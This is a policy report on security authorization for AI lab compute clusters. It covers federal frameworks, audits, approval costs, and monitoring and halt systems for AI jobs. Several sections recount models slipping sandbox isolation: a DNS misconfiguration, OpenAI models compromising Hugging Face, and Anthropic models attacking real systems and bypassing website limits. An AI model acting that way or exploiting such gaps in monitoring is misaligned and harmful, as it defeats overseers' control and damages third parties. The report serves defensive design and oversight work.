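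An AI lab could use this kind of pipeline to approve research code. The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed programs into the weight enclave, and automated tests could cut the wait for a signature from hours to minutes for a script that uses no new packages and writes only to approved locations. The lab can still require a person to decide about models, because no scanner can examine two terabytes of weights and predict what the model will do with a new tool.

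### The construct of 2025

In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced the implementation of a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that it replaces the Risk Management Framework, which officials had blamed for static checklists and manual work. But a chart, DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns every step of the old framework to one of five phases:

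| Phase | Steps of the old framework | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | The program picks its security requirements and forms a team that includes the people who will later defend the system |
| Build | Implement | Engineers put the requirements in place, and the system starts sending data to a monitoring service |
| Test | Assess | Analysts go through automated test reports and specialists fix weaknesses; high-risk systems also get a penetration test |
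| Onboard | Authorize | The defenders review the risk, validate the critical controls, and connect the system fully or partially |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff follow a set playbook for dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer decides whether to disconnect the system |

The biggest change in the construct is that defenders join during design. Under the old framework, a security operations center often gets involved with a system only after approval. Carroll describes the resulting disputes, in which the center asks for administrative access to an application it doesn't understand and could cause the outage it is supposed to prevent.

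Ten tenets accompany the phases, and DoD's *Strategic Tenets* defines each in a sentence. Most are older ideas. Automation, DevSecOps and continuous monitoring come from continuous authorization, while reciprocity and the use of shared services with inherited controls were in the old framework. The department also wants programs to concentrate on critical controls, base assessments on real threats, train staff for their roles, and keep missions going through an attack ("cyber survivability"). The tenth tenet, "operationalization", covers threat detection, incident response and compliance management.

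The tenets are too general for anyone to check. "Critical controls" is probably the most useful, because Carroll found that officials often demand several hundred controls without saying which ones matter most. But its one-sentence definition doesn't name the critical controls. Until an official publishes the list, a program manager still has to guess which controls are on it.

The department still seems early in implementing the construct. In August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, Carroll still described the Risk Management Framework as the governing framework and monitoring as something programs rarely achieve. The department's charts give no deadlines or number of systems to move. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, Shery Thomas, a technology officer at Navy Installations Command, said the biggest hurdle was getting people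 to stop thinking in three-year approvals. The construct is therefore better evidence of the department's goals than of what works.

Its partial onboarding and watch officer are still worth copying. Partial onboarding lets a system connect while it stays isolated and gets more sensors and another risk review, which gives the official an intermediate option between approval and refusal. The watch officer, on duty at 3 a.m., can disconnect a system without first finding the person who approved it.

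### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked several times whether agencies monitor as they should. In May 2023 it reported on 15 cloud systems at the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. The departments had plans for continuous monitoring but hadn't fully carried them out for some of the systems. In December 2023 GAO looked at how 23 agencies prepare for security incidents. Twenty had missed an August 2023 deadline for keeping detailed event logs, which investigators need to work out what an intruder did.

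A February 2023 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had chosen authorized commercial clouds. But their authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents about the clouds' risks when they granted and reassessed authorizations. Cloud providers also don't always supply complete documents, and agencies complained to GAO about this in 2024, according to Carroll.

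The most instructive audit for a lab is GAO's 2020 review of Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a government-wide program that gives agencies monitoring tools and dashboards. The audit covered the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had generally installed the tools and said they could see their networks better. But none had effectively met all of the program's key requirements, and none got an accurate count of the hardware on its network from the tools, partly because contractors hadn't always given each device a unique identifier.

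An error like that can hide an unapproved server. If a tool counted six of the example cluster's 64 servers twice, it would list 70. An unapproved server would then raise the count to 71 and could easily pass as another duplicate.

GAO chose the agencies and systems in the two smaller audits by judgment, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole government. The audits measured compliance, and none compared break-ins at well-monitored and badly monitored agencies, so they can't show how much good monitoring would have improved security. They are several years old, though Carroll's account from practitioners in 2026 largely matches their findings.

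Carroll mostly blames workload and incentives. An authorizing official may have only a handful of staff to cover hundreds of systems, and monitoring competes with new approvals for their time. Programs need compliance staff and automation that nobody paid for at the start. Officials then fall back on authorizations of one to three years and review the systems again when those expire. A lab with one cluster doesn't have the problem of scale, but it will have the same incentive problem unless reading the monitoring results is somebody's main job.

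The audits partly support the objection that monitoring produces dashboards instead of security. A dashboard shows whether a tool is running and how many findings are overdue. Managers can improve both measures without making an attack any harder, for instance by rating a weakness as moderate so that the deadline for fixing it is 90 days instead of 30. A dashboard that shows no problems may even do harm if the official takes it to mean that nobody needs to look further.

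Even flawed monitoring leaves the official better informed than none. The 2020 audit found bad data and unfinished work, but the agencies still said they had learned things about their networks. A dashboard can't show whether anyone would notice an attack and stop it in time, but a lab can measure that directly. Once a month, a staff member outside the monitoring team could use a test account to request a dummy weight file from a machine that isn't on the approved list. The lab would record how long it took to raise an alert, reach a person, get a decision and cut off access. Those four times are a better measure of security than the percentage of controls marked complete.

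### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has published these times for a real case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 20, during a training task that involved searching for information, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. It got through using OpenAI's misconfigured DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours.

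The delay came after the alert. Some of that time may have been spent deciding whether to stop, and some working out how. OpenAI has since announced a tool to help with how to stop. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI monitors and stops AI jobs. Monitoring models read the working model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from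 a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The example cluster should copy two strengths of this design. The halt happens in the inference engine, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function into an experiment. The design also fails closed for frontier research, so if Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the engine refuses every request until the service is back. Failing closed suits a test cluster, although it would be a bad choice for a flood-warning system.

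An agent that takes an action every ten seconds would take three or four more actions in 35 seconds and 900 more in 2.5 hours. But a program the model has already started in a sandbox could keep running after the model's output is cut off, so the example cluster's stop command should also shut down the sandboxes and close the network links.

The halt also would not stop a person from stealing the weights. Someone who plugged in a drive that writes two gigabytes a second could copy all two terabytes in about 17 minutes, without any model producing output. Only controls that block copying in advance, such as two-person approval, can stop a theft that quick.

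The decision to halt still takes time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced something worrying. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. An hour is long compared with 35 seconds, but the rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. An engineer who can't work out what happened is expected to stop the job, whereas most organizations would let it run.

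OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the example cluster ran nothing but monitored inference, about 427 of its 512 accelerators would run the tests and 85 would run the monitors.

### Logs and alerts in the example cluster

The example cluster could divide the work like this:

| What to log | Who or what reads it first | Response |
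|---|---|---|
| Every read of the weight storage | An automatic rule with a list of approved machines | Block at once; the watch officer investigates within 15 minutes |
| The model's commands, tool calls and reasoning | Automated monitors | Halt at once if a sandbox may have failed; otherwise the watch officer decides within 30 minutes |
| Name lookups and other traffic that tries to leave a sandbox | An automatic rule | Halt the job at once |
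| Data leaving the cluster | An automatic meter | Close the link at the daily limit until security staff can explain the traffic |
| Administrators' actions, and new accounts in the company login service | Security staff who aren't among the six administrators | Same day, or at once for an account that can reach the enclave |
| Software versions and settings | A daily comparison with the approved configuration | Undo the change or add it to the remediation plan |

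The first and fifth rows matter most for theft. The six administrators could alter ordinary logs, so the cluster should write a copy to storage they can't change. The list includes new accounts in the company login service because that service's administrators can create cluster users.

People can't read all of this. If 200 agents each took an action every ten seconds, they would take about 1.7 million actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, those would take nearly 290 hours to clear. If a second, slower monitor dismissed 99 percent of them, the watch officer would have 17 left, or about three hours of work. OpenAI's system has similar stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more.

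The second stage will also dismiss some real alarms, so the lab should have people reread a random sample of the dismissed cases, perhaps 20 a week. It should also run some of the monthly drills through the sandboxes to check whether the alarm gets through both stages.

The full text of the model's answers should stay inside the cluster, where the watch officer can read it. Only times, identifiers, counts and alerts need to go out over the fourth network link. This also keeps outgoing volume low enough for the 10-gigabyte daily limit to be a useful control.

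The watch officer should be able to stop any job without asking permission, and a mistaken stop shouldn't count against them. Restarting a job after a suspected escape should require approval from the authorizing official or a deputy who doesn't report to the research lead, because the research lead has an interest in restarting.

### Changes that need a new decision

Carroll notes that nobody has precisely defined which changes are "significant" enough to reopen a federal authorization. A program manager with an urgent update can call it insignificant and apologize later, or hold it back for months while the authorizing official's staff work through their queue, and both choices are bad for security.

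FedRAMP brought in clearer categories in 2025. A provider doesn't report routine changes. It reports moderate ones, which FedRAMP calls adaptive, within ten business days of finishing them. For "transformative" changes, which alter the risk of the service, it has to give at least 30 business days' notice. A six-week wait would be too long for a lab with weekly model versions, but the idea of sorting changes in advance works well. The decision letter for the example cluster could sort them as follows:

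| Change | Routine | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version that does no better than the approved one on a fixed set of hacking and escape tests | A version that clearly beats it |
| Tool | A tool that only reads data already in the sandbox | A tool that runs code, uses credentials or sends data outside the sandbox |
| Network | Replacing equipment on an approved route | Any new route across the authorization boundary or into the enclave |
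| Safeguards | The same reduction applied to a new routine version | Removing refusals on a new subject, such as biology in a cluster approved for hacking tests |
| People | A trained researcher joins an approved team | A new team with a different purpose |

The model row is the hardest to write. The lab should compare each version with the last one the official approved, because comparing it with the previous week's version would let 50 small improvements through without a review. The lab should also run these tests in the most restricted part of the cluster, before giving the new version any tools the tests don't need.

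A new version may pass a test that the approved version failed only because it got lucky. Suppose the set has 20 tests that the approved version fails, and an equally capable version has a 1 percent chance of passing each one. The chance of at least one lucky pass in a given week is about 18 percent, so the official would get nine or ten unnecessary reviews a year. Requiring the version to pass the same test twice in a row would reduce that to about one unnecessary review every ten years. But an escape that works once in a hundred tries is still dangerous when agents can try thousands of times. A single pass should therefore prompt a security engineer to investigate the model's actions that same day, and a repeated pass should reopen the decision.

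OpenAI offers a recent example of a trigger based on capability. According to its August account, it was already monitoring training and evaluations that used tools for models at or above a certain level. On August 7 it concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. That conclusion led it to extend the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

Some work can continue while a new decision is pending. The construct's partial onboarding suggests letting a markedly more capable version run on one server of eight accelerators, without a code tool and with every answer monitored, while the official reviews the evidence. The letter should let engineers install an urgent security patch immediately and report it within two working days, because waiting for approval would leave a known vulnerability unpatched.

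## What attack exercises and incidents show about approved systems

Monitoring data can show an authorizing official that the controls are still in place, but only a real or staged attack tests whether they would stop an intruder. The published results are fairly discouraging. Testers have often broken into military systems quickly, and in 2026 AI models reached real systems from test environments that labs believed were isolated. These results show that authorization doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, but because hardly any of them compare approved systems with similar unapproved ones, they are much weaker evidence of whether the process helps.

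### Weapon systems, 2012 to 2017

The best-known findings come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed test reports on weapon systems under development. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could have kept a system from performing its mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. The testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced tools.

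Many program officials believed their systems were secure and cited the controls they had put in place. In several tests, the controls existed but didn't work as intended. One system limited what each type of user could do, but a weakness elsewhere let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges. Officials told GAO that controls were "necessary, but not sufficient" and that penetration tests were a better sign of security than compliance documents.

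The systems were also poor at detecting attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems recorded the attack in logs that nobody read, and they would have passed an assessment that only checked whether logging was switched on.

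The most worrying case for an authorizing official is a program that had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Program officials had a solution but hadn't applied it, and they blamed a contractor. Better controls wouldn't have helped much, because officials already knew what was wrong.

GAO's findings are old, and they are weak evidence about authorized systems. The systems they cover were still in development, so their owners may have fixed some flaws before anyone used the systems, and the military had only recently begun applying its Risk Management Framework to weapons. GAO also chose the nine program offices it interviewed by judgment rather than at random.

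Some program officials dismissed the results because testers got inside information that an attacker wouldn't have. Test organizations and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that real attackers have far more time and money, and that the extra information partly makes up for the testers' disadvantage. The reply seems right, since one team had only 41 hours with its system. A short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a way in. If a skilled team has a 10 percent chance each week of finding a way in, a two-week test would find nothing 81 percent of the time, but an attacker with a year would almost certainly succeed.

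### The Pentagon's latest results

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses weapons before mass production. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of the 12 systems DOT&E assessed for survivability passed, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. The higher pass rate could be due to chance, since six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight even if the true rate were still 30 percent. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles, so it is a rough measure of computer security.

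DOT&E's separate cyber program is more relevant because it attacks networks already in use. The program supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, up from 45 in fiscal 2021, according to *Cyber Assessment Program*. DOT&E reports that red teams, the staff who play the attackers, are finding it harder to gain and keep access, but it gives no figures and the detailed results are classified. It also wants more resources for the red teams, so part of the difficulty may be that the red teams are falling behind. DOT&E had already warned in its fiscal 2022 account that shortages of people and resources limited how well the teams could imitate foreign states.

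Nine of the 2025 exercises tested physical security. At several facilities, the teams found weaknesses that would have let an intruder into the networks. This is a problem for systems that inherit their physical controls from the building. A lab that tests its cluster only with attacks over the network would miss such weaknesses.

DOT&E also lists off-limits networks and subsystems among the limitations of its tests. In the example cluster, a manager would probably want to exempt the company-wide login service, because an outage there would affect everyone. But a test that leaves out the service skips one of the most likely routes to the weights. The testers could attack a copy of the service instead.

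These results may become harder for outsiders to follow. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that DOT&E cut its oversight list from 251 programs to 152 after losing more than half its staff. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, although many remained online for anyone who had the addresses.

### Mythos and the classified systems

In 2026, US intelligence agencies tested classified government systems with Anthropic's Mythos model. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11 that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government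 systems, official says*, 2026).

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to reach it, make it work and get past any other controls protecting the secrets. Warner said Mythos completed enough of these steps to get into nearly every system, while the official said it found flaws in an unspecified number of systems. Both accounts are secondhand or anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim and would also be true if Warner's were. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that this was a red-team exercise and that nobody has claimed an outside breach.

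This is the closest the public record comes to a direct test of approved systems, since agencies normally may not run a classified system without an authorization. Even the limited account suggests that repair deadlines such as FedRAMP's 30 days for a high-risk weakness are too long. If an attacker with a similar model can find the weakness in an afternoon, the system is exposed for nearly the whole month. However, the owner can also run the model, and can do so before an attacker does.

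The public still doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, or what access Mythos had at the start. A model that starts with an administrator's account and the source code has a much easier task than one that attacks from the internet with neither. Without those details, nobody can use the exercise to estimate how long a classified system would withstand an attack.

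### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The failures in the AI labs' test environments show which assumptions an official should question before signing an authorization. They aren't evidence that authorization doesn't work, because those environments had no federal-style authorization.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and also systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data. On July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research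 independently investigated the models' behavior.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but its isolation depended on an internal service that models could reach and that had flaws nobody knew about. The library of vetted packages has a similar role in the example cluster. The lab should give the cluster its own copy of the library, on a machine with no route to any other network, and assume that a model may eventually take the machine over.

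OpenAI's monitors weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after learning what the models had done.

One internal team had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant that access was. Engineers fixed the problems they had found, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the models were online again. A rule requiring the authorizing official to approve any restart would have helped only if someone had told the official about the access in May.

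The design of the test seems to have contributed as well. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another came from that group. A lab can reduce the pressure that such tasks create by letting a model report that a task is impossible. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Testers should therefore remove a safeguard only when a particular test requires its removal.

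OpenAI has paused some training. It has also built more isolated sandboxes and added network controls, so that a single compromised service shouldn't be enough to let a model out.

### Anthropic's incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the environment connected to the internet. The models therefore had no isolation to get around, although testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. All four incidents that Anthropic eventually identified came from that partner's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

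One incident affected 15 real systems in about an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organizations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic notified them, so a lab can't count on a victim to notice an intrusion and report it.

Fortune describes one model that stopped when it concluded that the system it had breached wasn't part of the exercise. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, which suggests that the models didn't attack only because they thought the targets were fake. Anthropic nevertheless considers the misbehavior narrow because the models kept trying to solve their exercises and never hid what they had done.

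Anthropic then searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the search found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Mistakes in setting up a sandbox may therefore be a more common problem than flaws in the sandbox software.

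The October report covers less serious behavior, some of it on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms that Claude should not have submitted, and bypassing restrictions on public data. In one case, a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the exploitation of software flaws but is too strong for the form submissions.

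Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. This removes the risk for those tests but makes them somewhat less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the behavior also occurred in internal use, which the suspension does not cover.

NIST's catalog already has a family of controls for each of these failures:

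| Evidence | Assumption that failed | Control family | Check for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon system tests | A control that is in place also works | Assessment, authorization and monitoring | Attack the most important controls before approval |
| Mythos exercise | Flaws stay hidden until the owner fixes them | Risk assessment; system and information integrity | Have a strong model search a copy of the cluster for flaws |
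| OpenAI's sandbox | A validated sandbox stays isolated | System and communications protection | Assume the software library has fallen and test what a model could then reach |
| OpenAI's missed warnings | Early signs reach the people who can stop a test | Incident response | Plant a warning sign and time how long it takes to reach the official |
| Anthropic's testing partner | The partner's environment is offline | Configuration management; system and services acquisition | Try to reach an outside address from every sandbox before testing starts |
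| Anthropic's October report | A model with web access respects the limits of real sites | Access control | Use recorded copies of websites |

### Whether authorization is only paperwork

Critics of authorization could make a good case from this record. Program managers took a list of controls as proof of security, but testers got past those controls. Years later, an AI model found flaws within hours in systems that officials had presumably approved. NIST's baselines account for part of this gap between approval and security. Only the high baseline requires penetration testing, and none of the three requires red-team exercises.

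Supporters of the authorization process can argue that the same systems might have been even weaker without it. They can also note that most of the weapons GAO reviewed predate the framework, and that DOT&E's red teams now struggle more. But the military improved other things over those years. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E thought that even partial use of zero trust could help if well-trained, experienced defenders supported it. Better staff could explain the red teams' difficulty just as well as better authorizations could.

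The labs don't provide a fair comparison either. Their attackers were capable models that started inside the sandbox, whereas most government systems face people trying to get in. The labs also published their failures, and an agency with a similar failure might classify it. Even within government, the tested systems aren't a representative sample. DOT&E concentrates on expensive or important programs, which may have better defenses than an ordinary office network and also attract more capable attackers.

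A lab could run the missing comparison on its own cluster by giving one red team two weeks to reach dummy weights before engineers add the new controls, and a second team of similar skill two weeks afterward. If the first team reached the weights in two days and the second never did, the controls probably helped. With one cluster and two teams, the result would be rough because the second team might be less skilled, but the lab would learn more about its own controls than it could from the Pentagon's published totals.

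The evidence so far suggests that authorization can be more than paperwork. The program that left 19 of 20 weaknesses open had an accurate list of its problems, and an official with the power to refuse approval could have made it act on the list. But the evidence does discredit approvals based on documents alone. DTE&A, the Pentagon office for testing during development, advises programs to use cyber test results in control assessments and authorization decisions. Similarly, before the Air Force extended a new IT service from a few bases to the whole department, commanders asked DOT&E to assess the risk, and the result informed the approval.

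For the example cluster, the official should ask for an attack report in the authorization package. The testers would start once with an ordinary researcher's account and once with the model in its sandbox, and they would retry every weakness from earlier reports. If they reach the dummy weights by either route, the official should refuse approval until engineers have closed that route and the testers have failed to reopen it.

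## Time and money spent on approval: surveys and audits

An attack test before approval adds weeks to a process that many people in government already consider too slow. Nobody can say with much confidence how slow it is. Carroll, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched public sources and internal government repositories for benchmark data on how long authorizations take and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage of it. The partial evidence suggests that a first approval can easily take more than a year and that much of this time has little to do with security. A single company could avoid many of the delays, but it would still have to do the security work.

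### How long approval takes

Part of the problem is that people measure approval time from different starting points. Program managers count from the day the government awards the contract, contractors from the day they get clear requirements, and authorizing officials from the day they receive a complete package. Suppose a contractor signs in January, learns the requirements in July and submits a complete package the following April, and the official approves it in June. The program manager will correctly report 17 months, the contractor 11 and the official two.

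The most useful figures, cited by Carroll, come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. The firm has assessed systems for several federal organizations since 2016. Timelines ran as long as 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. For projects that took over a year, respondents also blamed unclear or inaccessible expectations on the official's side.

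This is fairly good evidence that access problems are common, but weak evidence about the typical wait. Carroll gives the longest time but no average, and the results would fit an average of nine months about as well as one of two years. The firm also sees only projects that hire outside help, and respondents may have been more willing to blame a government portal than their own paperwork.

At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced an official's backlog of more than a year. This is a single case, but it is unsurprising given officials' workload.

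Carroll also drew a rough timeline, meant as an illustration rather than a statistical estimate, from the experiences of program managers, contractors, assessors and officials' staff. In first-time approvals, programs spent a disproportionate share of the time looking for an official, finding out what that official wanted, categorizing the system and selecting controls, all before engineers put any controls in place. Programs that already have an authorization have done most of this work, so the later steps take up a larger share of their time. A lab's second cluster should therefore get approval much faster than its first.

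### What approval costs

Spending is somewhat better documented. GAO's *Cloud Security*, a January 2024 audit of FedRAMP, collected cost estimates from six agencies and 13 cloud companies for authorizations between 2020 and 2022, but few of them had tracked what they spent.

| Who paid | Estimated cost | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies sponsoring a cloud service | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000 per service; $12,000 at the lowest and $706,000 at the highest | One agency had no figures, and two others left out 23 services between them |
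| Companies seeking authorization | $300,000 to $3.7 million; about $12.4 million for eight companies together | Three companies had no figures and two didn't reply |

The eight companies reported spending an average of about $1.6 million, but they counted different costs. One reported $367,000, which covered only its outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. A similar assessor's fee would have been about an eighth of that total. Four of the eight left out labor, so the low end of the range is probably too low. The agencies also calculated their figures differently. Homeland Security included yearly assessments after approval, and Veterans Affairs applied one average of $380,000 to all 27 services it sponsored.

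Eight companies told GAO that changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow. Two had to replace their encryption. Four had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management because they ran one version of their service for commercial customers and another for the government. A lab's test cluster has no commercial version, so it avoids this duplication.

For a lab, waiting may cost more than the assessment. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, leaving the example cluster's 512 accelerators idle for a week wastes about $260,000. The most expensive authorization in the audit cost about as much as 14 idle weeks. The lab could reduce this loss by asking the official for an early, limited authorization to run a weaker model whose weights anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by copying them. Researchers could debug their test software on that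 model while the assessment of the full cluster continued.

### FedRAMP's faster reviews

FedRAMP has published the clearest before-and-after figures for approval times. According to FedRAMP (2025), the program was in crisis in late 2024. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and nearly 90 services were waiting. A new company could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found an agency to sponsor it. By September 2025, the program had cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days.

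That is a large improvement, but only in the last stage. If the whole process took 30 months and the final review took 12 of them, cutting the review to one month would still leave 18 months of finding a sponsor, changing the service and going through an assessment.

The reason for the improvement also matters to anyone who wants to copy it. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, reported that the average authorization time had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. It credited FedRAMP 20x, a reform announced in March 2025 that replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence. But in July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported nearly the same figure, under five weeks, for reviews on the traditional route, in which an agency sponsors the service. At that point, 20x had only just produced its first few authorizations.

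The program's September account is more convincing. Managers moved nearly all the staff onto the backlog. The FedRAMP Board also let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves as they had before. A lab could easily copy both changes, since neither needs new software. However, FedRAMP didn't report whether the faster reviews missed more weaknesses.

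Results for 20x are promising but few. FedRAMP's timeline lists an initial 12 authorizations from 26 submissions in the first pilot, which covered low-impact services, and eight from 14 in the second, which covered moderate-impact ones. The second pilot began on November 18, 2025, and FedRAMP granted the pilot's first authorizations less than 16 weeks later, on March 6, 2026. FedRAMP had limited the first group to three participants in order to move that quickly. In the first pilot, it authorized services for only 12 months, and each company had to bring its package up to the final requirements within that time.

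The full process is newer still. Class C, the successor to the moderate level, opened on August 31, 2026, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity had the first full Class C certification about nine weeks later. Nearly 100 products had begun the process. Nine weeks is a poor guide to how long the others will take, because Perplexity finished first and the figure excludes its preparation.

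The same caution applies to *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP Authorization for Vital Sign Tech* (Jamison, 2026), a trade press item about a company that finished the FedRAMP process in 62 days after partnering with Knox Systems. Such success stories rarely include the months before the partnership. FedRAMP also covers only unclassified cloud services, so none of these times apply to a classified cluster.

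### Which delays a lab would share

A lab with one cluster would spend no time finding an authorizing official, because it would have only one. In the military, the search can be harder. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, for areas such as aircraft, finance and space operations, and Carroll found no accessible directory of military officials and their powers. A drone system that guards a base, for example, might belong to the official for aircraft or the one for security forces. Programs respond by "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone willing to take them, and some prefer an official with a reputation for demanding less. A lab with several sites could recreate this problem if teams may choose where to apply, so it should assign each cluster to an official in advance.

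Government secrecy is one reason officials' expectations go unpublished. Some officials keep their forms on portals that need special credentials, some organizations store unclassified documents only on classified networks, and even blank templates may carry a restricted marking, so contractors have to guess what to submit. In Carroll's hypothetical case, a secure system's package waits for months and is then returned because a document is missing. Contracts can also be vague. A 2021 GAO review found that three of five weapon programs had awarded contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements, relying on phrases such as "comply with the RMF".

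A lab doesn't need restricted portals, but its official can still leave the real standard unwritten. This could be worse than in government, where a new official at least inherits a predecessor's templates. If the example cluster's official decides in the last week that sandboxes must run on separate physical servers, the engineers may have to rebuild part of the cluster.

**Disputes over categorization** would still occur, but in a milder form. Military programs often can't tell whether a development environment, which holds no classified data, needs impact level 4 or the stricter level 5. According to Carroll, most programs have hardened these environments to level 5 as a precaution, because moving up from level 4 halfway through is more disruptive than starting at level 5. A lab could waste money in the same way by putting every small research model in the weight enclave. But the lab's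 research lead and the official can settle the question in one meeting and record the reason.

A lab with one cluster and one approving official mostly avoids **repeated assessment**, unless outsiders also ask for evidence. An auditor under the White House accord, a government customer and an insurer could each want evidence about the same login gateway in a different format. A lab that takes on work with restricted intelligence would face repeated assessment in full, because the military and intelligence approvals for it use different controls, documents and assessment methods.

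**Security work** remains, and it may be larger in a lab than in most federal programs. The dedicated hardware, shielded rooms and signed code in the SL5 draft would take far longer than any paperwork. Assessors also need time to understand an unfamiliar system. Carroll describes assessors who ask cloud providers for physical hardware documents that don't apply to a cloud, or who struggle with containers. In the drone example, engineers spend weeks translating between AI and compliance terms, partly because some of the documents the assessor expects can't exist for an AI model. A lab that hires an experienced federal assessor would have to do the same kind of explaining for its sandboxes.

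No source divides the total time among these causes, so nobody can calculate how much faster a lab would be. Once the example cluster is finished, a rough schedule might be two weeks for the assessors, two for a red team, four for engineers to make repairs, one for the red team to try again, and three for the official to decide. Over those 12 weeks, idle accelerators would cost about $3.1 million. Having the assessors check finished parts while engineers are still installing the rest could save two weeks and about $520,000. The repairs are the longest stage, and also the hardest to predict because their length depends on what the red team finds.

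### What shortens approval

The cheapest remedy is to publish the critical controls, the ones an official insists on, before anyone starts building. Carroll recommends this for the whole government, along with a public list of which official covers what. Attackers could read the controls too, but Carroll answers this objection with a principle from cryptography, where experts publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret. The published controls would state what a system must achieve but not how it does so. A lab can avoid the dispute by sharing the controls only with its own staff.

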